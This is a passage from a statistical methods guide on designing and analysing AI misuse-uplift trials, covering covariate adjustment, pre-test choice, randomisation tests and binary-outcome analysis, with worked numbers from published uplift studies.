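- The usual formula for the standard error can be wrong in either direction, and a larger sample doesn't fix it.
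- Adjustment can make the estimate less precise, even in a large trial.

Freedman illustrates the bias with a trial of six people, in which one gets treatment A, one gets B and four get C. For every person, C gives a score exactly 2 points higher than A. Averaged over all 30 ways of assigning the six people, the regression estimates this difference at about 0.7. The slope is estimated from only the four people who get C and can even have the wrong sign. Freedman counted only 15 of the 30 assignments, and so also reported that regression reversed the order of A and B. With all 30 the reversal disappears, but the error about C remains.

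Freedman advised reporting how well the arms balanced, then the simple comparison of averages, and only then any regression. But his paper also shows that the adjusted estimate is unbiased, however small the trial, if the arms are the same size and the treatment changes everyone's score by the same amount.

### Lin's reply

Lin's *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data* (2013) kept Freedman's model and found that, in large samples, the problems Freedman had identified with regression adjustment were minor or easy to fix. Lin did not object to the advice to present simple averages first. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) presents his solution as the standard resolution of the dispute.

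The precision problem comes from forcing both arms to share one slope. The slopes may well differ in an uplift trial, because if AI helps weak participants more than strong ones, the slope will be flatter in the AI arm. Suppose one extra point on the pre-test goes with 0.8 extra points of outcome in the internet-only arm but 0.4 in the AI arm, and the AI arm again scored half a point higher on the pre-test.

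With 25 people in each arm, the overall pre-test average is a quarter of a point from each arm's own average. Adjusting each arm to that overall average with its own slope takes 0.1 points off the AI arm (0.4 × 0.25) and adds 0.2 to the other (0.8 × 0.25), for a total correction of 0.3. The ordinary regression uses a shared slope of about 0.6, which adjusts the AI arm too much and the other arm too little. As Lin notes, these two errors cancel, so the total correction is also 0.3.

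The errors no longer cancel when the arms differ in size. With 40 people in the AI arm and 10 in the other, the correct adjustment is 0.36, because the smaller arm's average is further from the overall average and its steep slope therefore gets more weight. The shared slope is now about 0.48, set mostly by the larger arm, and it gives an adjustment of only 0.24.

Lin's remedy is to let each arm have its own slope. This is done by subtracting the overall average from each pre-test score, then adding an interaction term to the regression that multiplies the result by arm. Lin proved that in large samples this version is at least as precise as the raw comparison, even if straight lines don't fit the data.

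He tested it in a simulation designed to be hard on adjustment, with 1,000 people and a covariate that predicted the treatment effect much better than it predicted the outcome. These are the standard errors:

| | 750 and 250 people | 500 in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.093 | 0.053 |
| Ordinary ANCOVA | 0.171 | 0.047 |
| ANCOVA with interaction | 0.081 | 0.047 |

Ordinary ANCOVA nearly doubled the standard error in the unbalanced trial and was harmless in the balanced one. According to Lin, it can be less precise than no adjustment in a large two-arm trial only if more than three-quarters of the participants are in one arm or the covariate covaries more with the treatment effect than with the expected outcome.

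Lin recommends the Huber–White or "sandwich" standard error, often called a robust standard error. It uses each person's own distance from the line instead of assuming, as the conventional formula does, that the scatter around the line is the same for everyone. In large samples it is either right or a little too cautious, and with two arms of equal size the same is true of the conventional formula.

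Adjustment needs more care in trials with three arms. In Anthropic's trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a regression with one slope for all arms would let the results of the earlier model's users affect the comparison between the new model and the internet-only arm. Freedman showed that this kind of adjustment can reduce precision even when all the arms are the same size. Fitting a separate slope for each arm solves this in theory, but the internet-only slope would be estimated from only six people.

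### What is left of the dispute at 20 to 50 people

Lin's guarantees are about large samples, so it is worth checking each of Freedman's complaints at the size of a typical misuse trial.

Bias matters least. For two equal arms, Lin gives a formula for its main part, which is zero unless uplift is a curved function of pre-test score. Suppose the curve is strong: compared with the average participant, people with mean pre-test scores gain half a point more, and people two SDs above or below the mean gain 1.5 points less. The bias is then 0.02 points with 50 people and 0.05 with 20, far smaller than the standard errors of about 0.46 and 0.74 at *r* = 0.6.

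Separate slopes don't lose much precision either if the arms are equal. Adjusting for one covariate inflates the variance by 1/(*N* − 4) with a common slope and by about 1/(*N* − 6) with separate slopes, or 6% and 7% with 20 people. Separate slopes also bring almost no benefit in a balanced trial, so ordinary ANCOVA is a reasonable choice there. The case for them is stronger when the arms are unequal, but the smaller arm may have too few people to estimate its own slope.

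A developer that repeats a similar trial for each new model can take the slope from an earlier trial. Lin points out that the estimate is unbiased if the slopes don't depend on the random assignment, for example because they come from earlier data. A somewhat wrong slope adds little variance, since the formula adds only (*a* − *r*)². If the best slope is 0.6 and the earlier trial suggested 0.4, the variance is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68% of the unadjusted figure. A 20-person trial that estimates the slope from its own data has the same variance.

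Freedman's complaint still matters for the standard error. Lin warns that the robust formula can give a standard error that is much too small in small samples or when a few people have extreme pre-test scores. In a plain comparison of two arms of ten, the classic version of the formula understates the variance by a tenth on average. With the usual cut-off of 1.96, this gives a false positive about 8% of the time instead of 5%. Lin tried two corrected versions, HC2 and HC3, on data from 157 male students at a Canadian university. The 95% intervals, corrected or not, all covered the truth between 94.4% and 95.1% of the time, but that sample was three to eight times as large as the ones considered here.

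A randomisation test avoids the formula. It starts from the assumption that AI made no difference to anyone, in which case every participant would have had the same outcome in either arm. The analyst can then:

1. Calculate the adjusted uplift from the real data.
2. Reassign the AI and internet-only labels at random, following the rules of the original randomisation, including any strata.
3. Recalculate the adjusted uplift with the outcomes and pre-test scores unchanged.
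4. Repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled uplift is at least as far from zero as the real one.

That proportion is the p-value. With 20 people in equal arms there are 184,756 possible assignments, and a computer can check them all. With 50 people there are too many, but a random sample of 10,000 is enough. The false-positive rate is correct at any sample size, even if the regression equation is wrong, because the test relies only on the researchers' own random assignment.

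However, the test checks whether AI affected anyone at all, which is not quite the same as estimating the average uplift. Researchers can build an interval by repeating the test for a range of possible uplifts and keeping those it doesn't reject, but this assumes that everyone gains the same amount. Lin notes that such intervals can be too narrow when the effect varies and the arms are unequal. Using the estimate divided by its robust standard error as the test statistic, instead of the estimate alone, fixes this in large samples. In small trials, equal arms remain the best protection against intervals that are too narrow.

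### Choosing the covariate in advance

Both sides of the dispute worry that researchers who choose their adjustment after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the answer they like, and no formula can fix this. Lin thinks this danger, along with transparency, is the best reason to report unadjusted results. He calls the raw difference the "hands above the table" estimate, since nobody can have arrived at it by trying several models.

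It is possible to work out how much damage a modest amount of freedom does. Suppose that AI has no effect and that the pre-test correlates at 0.6 with the outcome. An analyst could compare the raw outcomes, compare the change scores or use ANCOVA, and each method alone gives a false positive 5% of the time. An analyst who runs all three and reports the best will find something significant about 10% of the time. The rate doubles instead of tripling because the three estimates are correlated. (ANCOVA's correlates at 0.8 with the raw comparison and 0.89 with the change scores.)

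That is for one covariate and three familiar methods, any of which a reviewer would accept. Five background questions can go into a regression in 32 combinations, and interactions, alternative scoring and outlier removal add more options. In a misuse trial, a developer might instead be tempted to choose the analysis that finds no uplift. Searching for a non-significant result makes missed effects more common, and an interval that excludes the true uplift would mislead readers just as badly.

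Vickers and Altman say that researchers should specify the method of analysis in the trial protocol, and that it is incorrect to pick whichever analysis gives the more significant result. For an uplift trial, the protocol should state which pre-test will be used and how it will be scored, whether each arm gets its own slope, and which standard error or randomisation test will produce the main result. The report can give the raw difference next to the adjusted one. If the two differ a lot, readers can see why from the pre-test averages.

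### CUPED and AI-predicted outcomes

Technology companies use the same idea in website experiments, where it is called CUPED (controlled experiments using pre-experiment data). The covariate is usually the user's own past behaviour, such as their number of purchases in the month before the experiment. Analysts subtract a multiple of the covariate from each user's result, and the best multiple is the regression slope.

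*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) reports an online platform's test of a new way of ranking search results. In a sample of 2,500 users per arm, adjusting for past conversions reduced the variance by 15.5%, which implies an *r* of about 0.39. Online experimenters already have this covariate in their logs, and with thousands of users, estimating a slope loses a negligible amount of precision. Uplift researchers have no such record of past performance on the task, so they have to create one with a pre-test.

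Arbour and colleagues were mainly interested in a newer source of covariates. A language model reads what researchers know about each participant before the experiment and predicts that person's outcome. Researchers then adjust for the prediction as they would for a pre-test score. If the predictions are poor, the slope falls towards zero and the estimate goes back to the raw difference. The gains were modest:

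| Experiment | People analysed | Saving from AI prediction | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey on green energy | 600 | 13.7% | 16.4% with predictions for both arms and 27 survey scales |
| Survey on organ donation | 600 | 2.1% | 4.5% with predictions for both arms and 27 survey scales |
| Marketing emails | 42,613 | 1.1% | 2.9% from a simple regression on customer data |
| Search ranking | 5,000 | 1.3% | 15.5% from past conversions, 16.4% with both |

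These savings are in variance, so even the largest shortens an interval by less than a tenth. Ordinary covariates usually bring modest savings too. Arbour and colleagues cite a review of eight social experiments with a median saving of about 25%, and a comparison across 50 medical trials with a median of 13% for continuous outcomes. These correspond to *r* values of 0.5 and 0.36. Savings for yes-or-no outcomes were smaller, at 5%.

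Less careful uses of the predictions made the estimates worse. Subtracting the predictions from the outcomes, which fixes the slope at 1, increased the variance by 36% in the organ donation survey and by 8% in the green energy one. Using the predictions as each person's missing outcome in the other arm was worse still. In the green energy survey, this method gave an effect of −0.20, while the raw comparison gave +0.25.

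Arbour and colleagues recommend routinely adjusting for AI predictions because it "does no harm". That holds for their samples, which all had at least 600 people. In a 50-person uplift trial, a covariate has to explain about 2% of the variance before adjusting for it improves precision, so the organ donation predictions would have made no difference and the email predictions would have made the estimate slightly less precise. Predictions are even less likely to help when the trial already adjusts for a good pre-test. In the search experiment, they removed only about 1% of the variance left after adjusting for past conversions, which would improve precision only in a trial of roughly 100 people or more.

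The method might still suit uplift trials, because participants often write a good deal before they start, including CVs, descriptions of their laboratory experience and free-text answers on the pre-test. Arbour and colleagues found that language models are more useful when the information is unstructured text. Researchers could adjust only for a language model's grade of the written pre-test answers, which would avoid adding a second covariate.

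The predictions must use only information recorded before randomisation, and the model must not see anyone's arm or outcome. A researcher can also reword a prompt until the adjusted uplift crosses a threshold, so Arbour and colleagues advise specifying the adjustment procedure in advance. The simplest way to do this in an uplift trial is to generate and save the predictions before assigning the first participant to an arm.

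## What should be measured before randomisation?

A pre-test that predicts the outcome well can improve a trial's precision as much as adding many participants. Researchers can choose from a test of subject knowledge, a test of general reasoning, a measure of skill with AI tools, self-rated experience, and a short practice task done without AI. Published uplift trials rarely report how well any of these predicted the results. The most detailed evidence comes from a laboratory trial with 153 novices, in which prior experience of the subject barely predicted the results.

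### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran this trial in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory methods, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone on five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Both arms could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and the AI arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before assignment.

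An independent statistician randomised people within two strata, those who preferred the morning session and those who preferred the afternoon. The stratification was purely logistical, because the arms worked in separate spaces and each space needed enough workstations for every session. The researchers didn't choose any stratification variable for its expected ability to predict success.

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%) succeeded in all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The researchers compared the arms with Fisher's exact test, which uses only these counts, and didn't adjust for session or any covariate. The p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to AI, was 0.76. With only nine successes, there was little for a covariate to predict.

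More people succeeded at cell culture, which meant keeping cells alive through several rounds of growth. The success rate was 69% with AI and 55% without it (p = 0.059). The researchers used this task to study which participants did well. Their odds ratios are per SD of each measure, with 95% intervals in brackets. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if people with a given score have an even chance of success, an odds ratio of 1.95 means that people who score one SD higher have a 66% chance.

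| Measure | Both arms | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 1.91 (1.24–2.94) | 1.95 (1.11–3.44) | 1.84 (0.94–3.62) |
| Prior biology experience | 1.02 (0.72–1.43) | 1.21 (0.75–1.95) | 0.82 (0.50–1.36) |
| Prior experience with language models | 1.05 (0.75–1.48) | 1.35 (0.84–2.17) | 0.78 (0.46–1.31) |

Nonverbal reasoning, tested with visual pattern puzzles, was the only one of the three that predicted success. It was a statistically significant predictor in the internet arm but not in the AI arm. The two estimates were almost the same, though, so the trial provides no evidence that reasoning mattered less with AI. An odds ratio of 1.91 corresponds to an *r* of roughly 0.3, so adjusting for reasoning would remove about 9% of the variance. For biology experience, even the top of the interval corresponds to an *r* of only about 0.17, or 3% of the variance.

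The effect of AI didn't differ significantly between people who scored high and low on any of these measures, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a difference. For each extra SD of biology experience, the data are consistent with AI's effect on the odds being multiplied by anything from 0.34 to 1.36.

The paper describes these measures as baseline characteristics, but the team collected its baseline surveys in the fifth session, after participants had started work in their arms. The 127 people who took the reasoning test did so at the end of the trial. Eight weeks of laboratory work probably doesn't change anyone's reasoning much, and the two arms had similar average scores, so the odds ratio is still a fair guide to what an early test would have predicted. But adjusting for the test score in this trial would have made the estimate less precise, because leaving out the 26 people without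 a score raises the variance by about 20%, which is more than the adjustment reduces it.

### What still varies among novices

Biology experience probably failed as a predictor because recruitment had removed most of the variation in it. Participants averaged about 5 points on a survey scored from 0 to 30.

This kind of screening weakens the correlation between a pre-test and the outcome. In the mixed 50-person example, suppose a knowledge test correlates at 0.6 with the outcome and both have an SD of 2. If admitting only novices reduces the SD of the knowledge scores to 1, and each extra point of knowledge still goes with 0.6 points of outcome, knowledge contributes 0.6² × 1² = 0.36 to the outcome variance. The unexplained variance is still 2.56, so the test now explains 0.36 ÷ 2.92, or 12% of the total, instead of 36%, and its *r* falls to 0.35.

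The trial doesn't lose precision this way. The screened version could detect an uplift as small as 1.35 points without adjustment, and both the screened and mixed versions could detect 1.27 points after adjustment. Screening and adjusting remove the same variance, so a team that has done one gains little from the other.

Recruiters rarely screen for general reasoning, so scores on a reasoning test can still vary widely among novices. Active Site's participants averaged about 115 on the reasoning test, compared with 100 in the general population, but their SD was still 12 to 13, compared with 15. A reasoning test can therefore be useful in a trial of novices even when a knowledge test predicts little.

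Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect, and in a varied sample they can be quite accurate. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) tested 179 university students, mostly engineering undergraduates, before assigning them to study a technical subject with ChatGPT or with other resources. Students' ratings of their own knowledge of machine learning correlated at 0.71 with their test scores. For the narrower subject of how language models work, the correlation was 0.60. If a test correlates at 0.6 with the outcome, and self-ratings predict the outcome only because they track the test, the ratings will correlate with the outcome at 0.71 × 0.6 = 0.43. Adjusting for them would remove 18% of the outcome variance, half as much as adjusting for the test.

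Beginners may judge their own knowledge less accurately, since it takes some knowledge to notice what is missing. Zhang and colleagues found overconfidence in both arms of their novice trial. When participants with only the internet said they were 100% sure of an answer, they averaged about 35% accuracy.

Of the candidate measures, an unaided practice task is closest to the outcome, because it needs the same reading, searching and writing. The Active Site data suggest that people who do well on one task tend to do well on others. The researchers fitted several models to the results of all five tasks, and those with a term for each person's general skill predicted unseen results much better than those without. The design explains part of this advantage, since anyone who left early failed the remaining tasks, and people had to succeed at one task before trying another. But the advantage remained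 among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Participants evidently differed in lasting ways that the experience survey did not capture, and a practice task might have detected some of these differences.

### Unreliable tests and tests that are too hard

The right subject is not enough if the test measures it badly. The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from lasting differences between people and not from lucky guesses or lapses of attention. If the same people took two equally good versions of the test, their two sets of scores would correlate at that figure. Unreliability in a pre-test doesn't bias the estimated uplift in a randomised trial, but it reduces the saving:

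*r*² = *r*² with error-free measurement × reliability of pre-test × reliability of outcome

A pre-test with a reliability of 0.5 reduces variance by half as much as a perfectly reliable one. Careless grading of the outcome makes this reduction smaller in the same way.

Adding more questions of the same kind averages out the luck. Suppose that a perfectly reliable pre-test would have an *r* of 0.7 in the 50-person example, and that a 10-question version has a reliability of 0.5:

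| Questions | Reliability | *r* | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1.30 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 1.24 |

Lengthening the pre-test from 10 questions to 40 improves precision as much as recruiting about 12 more people. In a trial where each person works for two days, the extra half hour of testing costs far less than the additional recruits.

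A longer pre-test doesn't help if the questions are too hard, because nearly everyone is guessing and the differences in scores are luck. A right-or-wrong question separates people best when about half of them get it right. If a share *p* answer correctly, the variance of the answers is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but less than 0.05 when *p* is 5% or 95%. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with only the internet scored around 5% on the biology questions. A pre-test that hard would hardly distinguish one novice from another.

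Anand and Idan tried to prevent this by including two to four easy questions in their 15-question pre-test, such as what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate. Easy questions can stop people from giving up, but a question that nearly everyone gets right is as poor at distinguishing participants as one that nearly everyone gets wrong. Most of the questions should be moderately difficult for the people in the trial, and a small pilot with similar people will show roughly which those are.

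### Does a pre-test still predict results when people have AI?

If AI helps weak participants more than strong ones, a pre-test will predict unaided scores better than AI-assisted scores.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of such narrowing. In the study, 1,174 adults in Argentina diagnosed a business problem from several documents and wrote an email to their boss with their answer. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.548 SDs higher than people with less. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, the gap was 0.139 SDs. If the two groups were the same size and the spread within each stayed the same, education would explain about 7% of the variance in scores without AI and about 0.5% with it. When everyone then answered follow-up questions without AI, a gap of 0.2 SDs reappeared among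 the people who had used it.

In a trial with equal arms and the same SD in each, the amount by which pre-test adjustment reduces the required sample size depends on the average of the two arms' correlations between pre-test and outcome. If the correlation is 0.6 in the internet arm but 0.2 in the AI arm, the average is 0.4, and the minimum detectable effect in the 50-person example is 1.45 points, compared with 1.27 if the correlation were 0.6 in both arms. A team that estimates *r* only from people working without AI can therefore plan a trial that is too small.

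AI often narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers, but not always. Cruces and colleagues review earlier studies in which AI helped weaker workers more, including an experiment where consultants in the lower half improved by about 43% and those in the upper half by 17%. They also describe a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, in which AI advice raised the results of those already doing well and lowered the results of those doing badly, and a debating competition in which stronger debaters gained more from AI.

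Anand and Idan's trial also points away from narrowing, although they conclude that AI reduced inequality based on prior knowledge. Among students without ChatGPT, those with low pre-test scores improved most by the final exam. Improvements were more even with ChatGPT, though the difference was not statistically significant. Weaker students therefore caught up less with AI than without it, so the pre-test may have predicted final scores at least as well in the AI arm. These students used AI to study for an exam, whereas the adults in Argentina had it while doing the task itself. Cruces and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good answers even when they put in little effort. Narrowing seems likeliest where AI can do most of the task, which would explain why reasoning predicted success equally well in both arms of a hands-on laboratory trial.

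A measure of skill with AI, on the other hand, predicts little about how people will do without AI. If it correlates at 0.5 with the outcome in the AI arm and at 0 in the internet arm, the average correlation is 0.25, and adjusting for the measure reduces the variance by only 6%.

Measuring participants' skill with AI before randomisation is mainly useful for showing whom AI helps. Anand and Idan report that skill at prompting and checking a chatbot predicted who gained most from it, while grades and pre-test scores did not. However, they describe this measure inconsistently. They list it among the self-ratings collected before the trial, but later say that participants never rated it and that the researchers inferred it from behaviour. In the Active Site trial, self-reported experience with language models didn't predict success, even in the AI arm. A better measure might be a short exercise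 with a chatbot on an unrelated topic, which everyone could do at the end of their introductory training.

### Why measurement can't wait until after assignment

A covariate is safe to adjust for when access to AI can't have affected it. A measure taken later doesn't have that guarantee.

Suppose researchers forget the pre-test and give a knowledge quiz a week into the trial. By then, AI has taught people enough to put the AI arm one point ahead. Adjustment subtracts the slope times that difference, so with a slope of 0.6 and a true uplift of one point, the adjusted uplift is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The analyst has treated part of the AI's effect as a difference in starting ability.

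Adjusting for how much each participant used the AI can distort the uplift estimate. Everyone in the internet arm has zero hours of use, so the regression estimates the slope for hours from the AI arm alone. The adjusted uplift is then the estimate for someone who had access to AI but never used it. Suppose AI adds one point to everyone's score and people in the AI arm average five hours of use. If weaker participants ask for help more often, and each extra hour goes with a score 0.2 points lower, the adjusted uplift would be 2 points. If keen, able participants use it more, and each extra hour goes with a score 0.2 points higher, the adjusted uplift would be zero.

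For the same reason, usage data can't show how much AI helps. In the Active Site trial, some participants hardly used the models and others used up to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, which the paper cites as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. But the trial did not randomise usage. If struggling participants asked more questions, the models could have helped them a good deal without any visible link between use and success. The interval for the odds ratio, 0.71 to 2.73 per SD, is also wide enough to include a strong link.

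The same trial included a task that could have been a good pre-test. Everyone had to practise measuring small volumes of liquid accurately before moving on to the harder tasks, but they did this after assignment, when half of them had AI to help. The typical participant in the AI arm passed after about two days, compared with about three in the internet arm. Adjusting for that result would remove some of the effect the trial was trying to measure. If everyone had done the task unaided in the week before assignment, the result would have been a safe covariate.

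The late surveys are a milder case. When participants rated their past experience of pipetting in the fifth session, they had already been practising it for days, and those in the AI arm had used the models for a week when they were asked how useful AI is. The arms gave similar answers on every survey measure, so any distortion was probably small.

Dropout can cause the same bias, because analysing only the people who finish selects on something that happened after assignment. In Anand and Idan's trial, 20 people left the group without ChatGPT and 9 left the group with it. Anand and Idan think this favoured ChatGPT, but the direction depends on who left. If the weakest students in the group without ChatGPT gave up, those who stayed in that group were stronger than average and the trial understated the uplift. A pre-test lets researchers compare the people who left with those who stayed, and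 adjusting for it corrects the part of the imbalance that it predicts.

### What a pre-test gives away

Taking a test can change how people perform later, an effect called pre-test sensitisation. People might learn a fact from a question, and a question can also alert them to what matters by naming a method they would not have thought to look up.

A pre-test biases the estimated uplift if it helps one arm more than the other, but not if it raises everyone's score by the same amount. Technical terms in the pre-test may greatly help participants who have only a search engine, while a chatbot would have supplied those terms anyway, so the pre-test would hide some of the uplift. Alternatively, it might help novices ask the chatbot better questions, which would exaggerate the uplift. Either error matters in a misuse trial because real attackers won't have taken the pre-test.

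The Solomon four-group design, which the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949, can detect this. Researchers randomise people to AI or internet only and also to take the pre-test or skip it. The results might look like this:

| | With AI | Internet only | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the pre-test | 6.2 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Skipped it | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

In the internet arm, people who took the pre-test scored 0.6 points higher than those who skipped it, so they learned something from it. Uplift was 0.4 points lower among people who took the pre-test, and this change in uplift is the sensitisation that matters.

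Most uplift trials are too small for this design. Comparing uplift between two halves of a sample is as hard as comparing it between experts and students. With 50 people in four groups, the trial could only detect a difference in uplift of about 3.2 points or more, eight times the difference in the table. Half the participants would also have no pre-test score to adjust for. The design makes more sense in a large trial on a harmless task, where a team can check one kind of pre-test and then use it in smaller trials.

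A small trial has to rely on a carefully written pre-test instead. The safest pre-test is unrelated to the task, such as a set of pattern puzzles, and may be enough for novices. A knowledge test can cover neighbouring topics that need the same background, without naming the trial's materials, methods or steps. Researchers shouldn't give participants their scores or the correct answers, and should collect the question papers. A practice task reveals the most because it shows participants the format and what graders look for, so it should use a problem from a different part of the field.

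Reusing pre-test questions is especially risky when participants have time to look up the answers. Several questions in Anand and Idan's final exam had already appeared in the pre-test, and participants had three days of study in between. Anyone who remembered a question could look for the answer, and the ChatGPT group could ask ChatGPT for it.

They were more careful about incentives. Participants had 30 minutes for the pre-test, without outside help, and didn't know how the researchers would use it. Not knowing this matters because people may deliberately score badly if they think a low score will get them extra support or make their later improvement look larger. Researchers can reduce this temptation without describing the design by telling participants that the test won't affect their pay and that nobody passes or fails.

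## What changes when the outcome is success or failure?

So far each participant has had a score, such as 0 to 10, but many uplift trials record only whether a person succeeded. Graders can judge this without knowing who used AI. Success is also often closest to what a misuse trial is meant to measure, because a laboratory procedure that is almost right may produce nothing. In the Active Site trial, participants succeeded at a task if their submitted samples or results met set criteria.

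A small trial with a yes-or-no outcome can detect only large effects. With 25 people in each arm, the smallest improvement it can detect with 80% power is about 37 percentage points, such as a rise from 32% to 68%. Adjusting for a pre-test can help here too, but the usual method changes what the trial estimates and can fail when few people succeed.

### An odds ratio that moves without any imbalance

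The usual method is logistic regression. A straight line could predict success rates below 0% or above 100%, so logistic regression fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds instead:

log odds of success = constant + *a* × pre-test score + *b* × arm

Here *b* compares people with the same pre-test score, and e to the power *b* is the odds ratio for AI. In the linear equation for scores, *b* estimates the same average uplift whether or not the pre-test is included. That is not true here. Suppose half of each arm are experts and half are students:

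| | Success with AI | Success without AI | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 4.00 |
| Students | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 4.00 |
| Everyone | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 3.45 |

AI multiplies the odds of success by 4 for experts and by 4 for students, but by only 3.45 for the two groups combined. The arms are perfectly balanced, so chance differences between them can't explain the gap. The overall odds come from averaging the groups' success rates in each arm, which gives odds closer to even than averaging their log odds would. This brings the two arms' odds closer together.

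Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) gives an example in which the odds ratio is 8.0 in each of two patient groups but 4.8 in the combined population. Differences and ratios of success rates don't have this problem. In the table, the difference is 30 points in every row.

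A logistic regression that includes expertise estimates an odds ratio of 4.00, and one that leaves it out estimates 3.45. Both are correct, because the first applies to people at a given level of expertise and the second to the whole group. A developer who adjusts for a strong pre-test in one trial and for nothing in the next could therefore report different odds ratios for two models that help people equally.

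Adjustment can also make the test slightly more powerful even though it raises the standard error. In a 50-person trial with these success rates, including expertise raises the standard error of the log odds ratio from about 0.59 to 0.64, but it raises the log odds ratio itself proportionally more, from 1.24 to 1.39.

### Predicting both outcomes for everyone

The remedy is to use the logistic regression only for making predictions. The FDA lists the steps, which give what statisticians call a standardised or g-computation estimate:

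1. Fit the logistic regression to everyone's results, with arm and the chosen covariates.
2. Predict each person's chance of success with AI, whichever arm they were in.
3. Average these predictions over the whole sample.
4. Predict each person's chance of success without AI, and average those too.
5. Take the difference between the two averages, or their ratio.

Suppose chance puts 16 of the 25 experts in the AI arm, and people succeed at exactly the rates in the table. The success rate is 69.2% in the AI arm and 30.8% in the other arm, a raw difference of 38.4 percentage points. The regression recovers the success rates for experts and students, so its predictions for the whole group average 65% with AI and 35% without. The standardised difference is 30 points, which is the true uplift for this group.

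In large samples, the standardised estimate is reliable even when the logistic equation is wrong, whereas the logistic coefficient generally isn't (Alene, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt, 2026, *On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials*). This is because fitting the equation by maximum likelihood, the standard method, makes the average prediction for the people in each arm equal that arm's actual success rate, so the model can only correct for differences in covariates. The FDA cites David Freedman, who criticised linear adjustment, as one of its sources for standardisation.

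The FDA accepts an unadjusted comparison as the main analysis, and estimates either for the whole population or for people with given characteristics. Researchers should specify in advance which estimate they want. In most uplift trials, the difference in success rates for the whole group is easier to interpret, because it is the number of additional people out of 100 who would succeed.

### How much of a yes-or-no outcome a covariate explains

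For a yes-or-no outcome, the saving from a covariate depends on the success rate, *p*. The outcome's total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%. Let β be the log odds ratio for one SD of the covariate. The logistic curve has a slope of *p*(1 − *p*) at a success rate of *p*, so a person who scores one SD higher has a chance of success that is higher by about

β × *p*(1 − *p*)

This is the SD of the part of the outcome that the covariate predicts. Squaring it gives the variance explained, and dividing by the total variance gives

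share explained ≈ *p*(1 − *p*) × β²

Nonverbal reasoning had an odds ratio of 1.95 in the Active Site trial's internet arm, where 55% succeeded at cell culture. The log of 1.95 is 0.67, so β² is 0.45, and the share explained is 0.247 × 0.45, or about 11%. (The approximation is a little generous for an odds ratio this large. A fuller calculation gives about 9%.)

The same odds ratio explains much less when success is rare:

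| Success rate | Share explained at an odds ratio of 1.95 |
|---|---|
| 55% | 11% |
| 30% | 9% |
| 20% | 7% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 6.6% | 2.7% |

The bottom row is the internet arm's success rate on the trial's main outcome. If reasoning predicted success on that outcome as strongly as it predicted success at cell culture, adjusting for it would have improved precision about as much as adding four participants to a trial of 153. At that success rate, a covariate would need an odds ratio of almost 4 per SD to explain 11% of the variance.

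In the trial's main comparison, people with AI were an estimated 0.79 times as likely to finish, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Removing 2.7% of the variance would have narrowed that interval by less than 2%, so a better pre-test could not have made the comparison conclusive.

The researchers could hardly have known this when they planned the trial. They expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish, and at those rates the same covariate would have explained about 9%. A team that counts on a pre-test to make up for a small sample should check how much the pre-test would help if success were much rarer than expected.

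### When the logistic fit breaks down

When success is rare, the regression can also fail to give a finite estimate. Suppose that 31 of 153 participants answer yes to a background question unrelated to success, and that nine participants succeed. There is about a 12% chance that none of the nine answered yes. The best-fitting model then gives anyone who answered yes a zero chance of success, which requires a log odds ratio of minus infinity. This problem, called separation, occurs when a covariate or a combination of covariates perfectly predicts the outcome for some or all participants. Software usually stops at a very large positive or negative estimate with an enormous standard error.

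The treatment arm can also cause separation. If 6.6% of people would succeed with only the internet, an internet-only arm of 25 people has no successes 18% of the time. If anyone in the AI arm then succeeds, the estimated odds ratio for AI is infinite.

Separation is common in small trials. In simulated dose-finding trials, *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) found complete separation 18% of the time with 49 people, 3.4% with 98 and never with 490. *Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials* (Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues, 2026) simulated trials of 30 to 150 people with a 20% success rate in the control arm and two yes-or-no covariates. With 30 or 60 people and strong covariates, separation occurred in up to about 30% of trials. The software failed to converge in only 0.0036% of all runs, so an analyst who relies on error messages will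 miss most cases.

Separation caused by covariates did little harm to the standardised estimates in those simulations, because an infinite coefficient only makes some predictions 0% or 100%, and their averages remain sensible. Separation caused by the arm affected nearly every method, and dropping covariates didn't fix it.

A common fix for an infinite odds ratio is Firth's penalised regression, which always gives a finite estimate. With no covariates, it is equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure to each arm. If none of 25 people succeed without AI and four of 25 succeed with it, the estimated success rates become 1.9% and 17.3%, and the odds ratio is about 11 instead of infinity.

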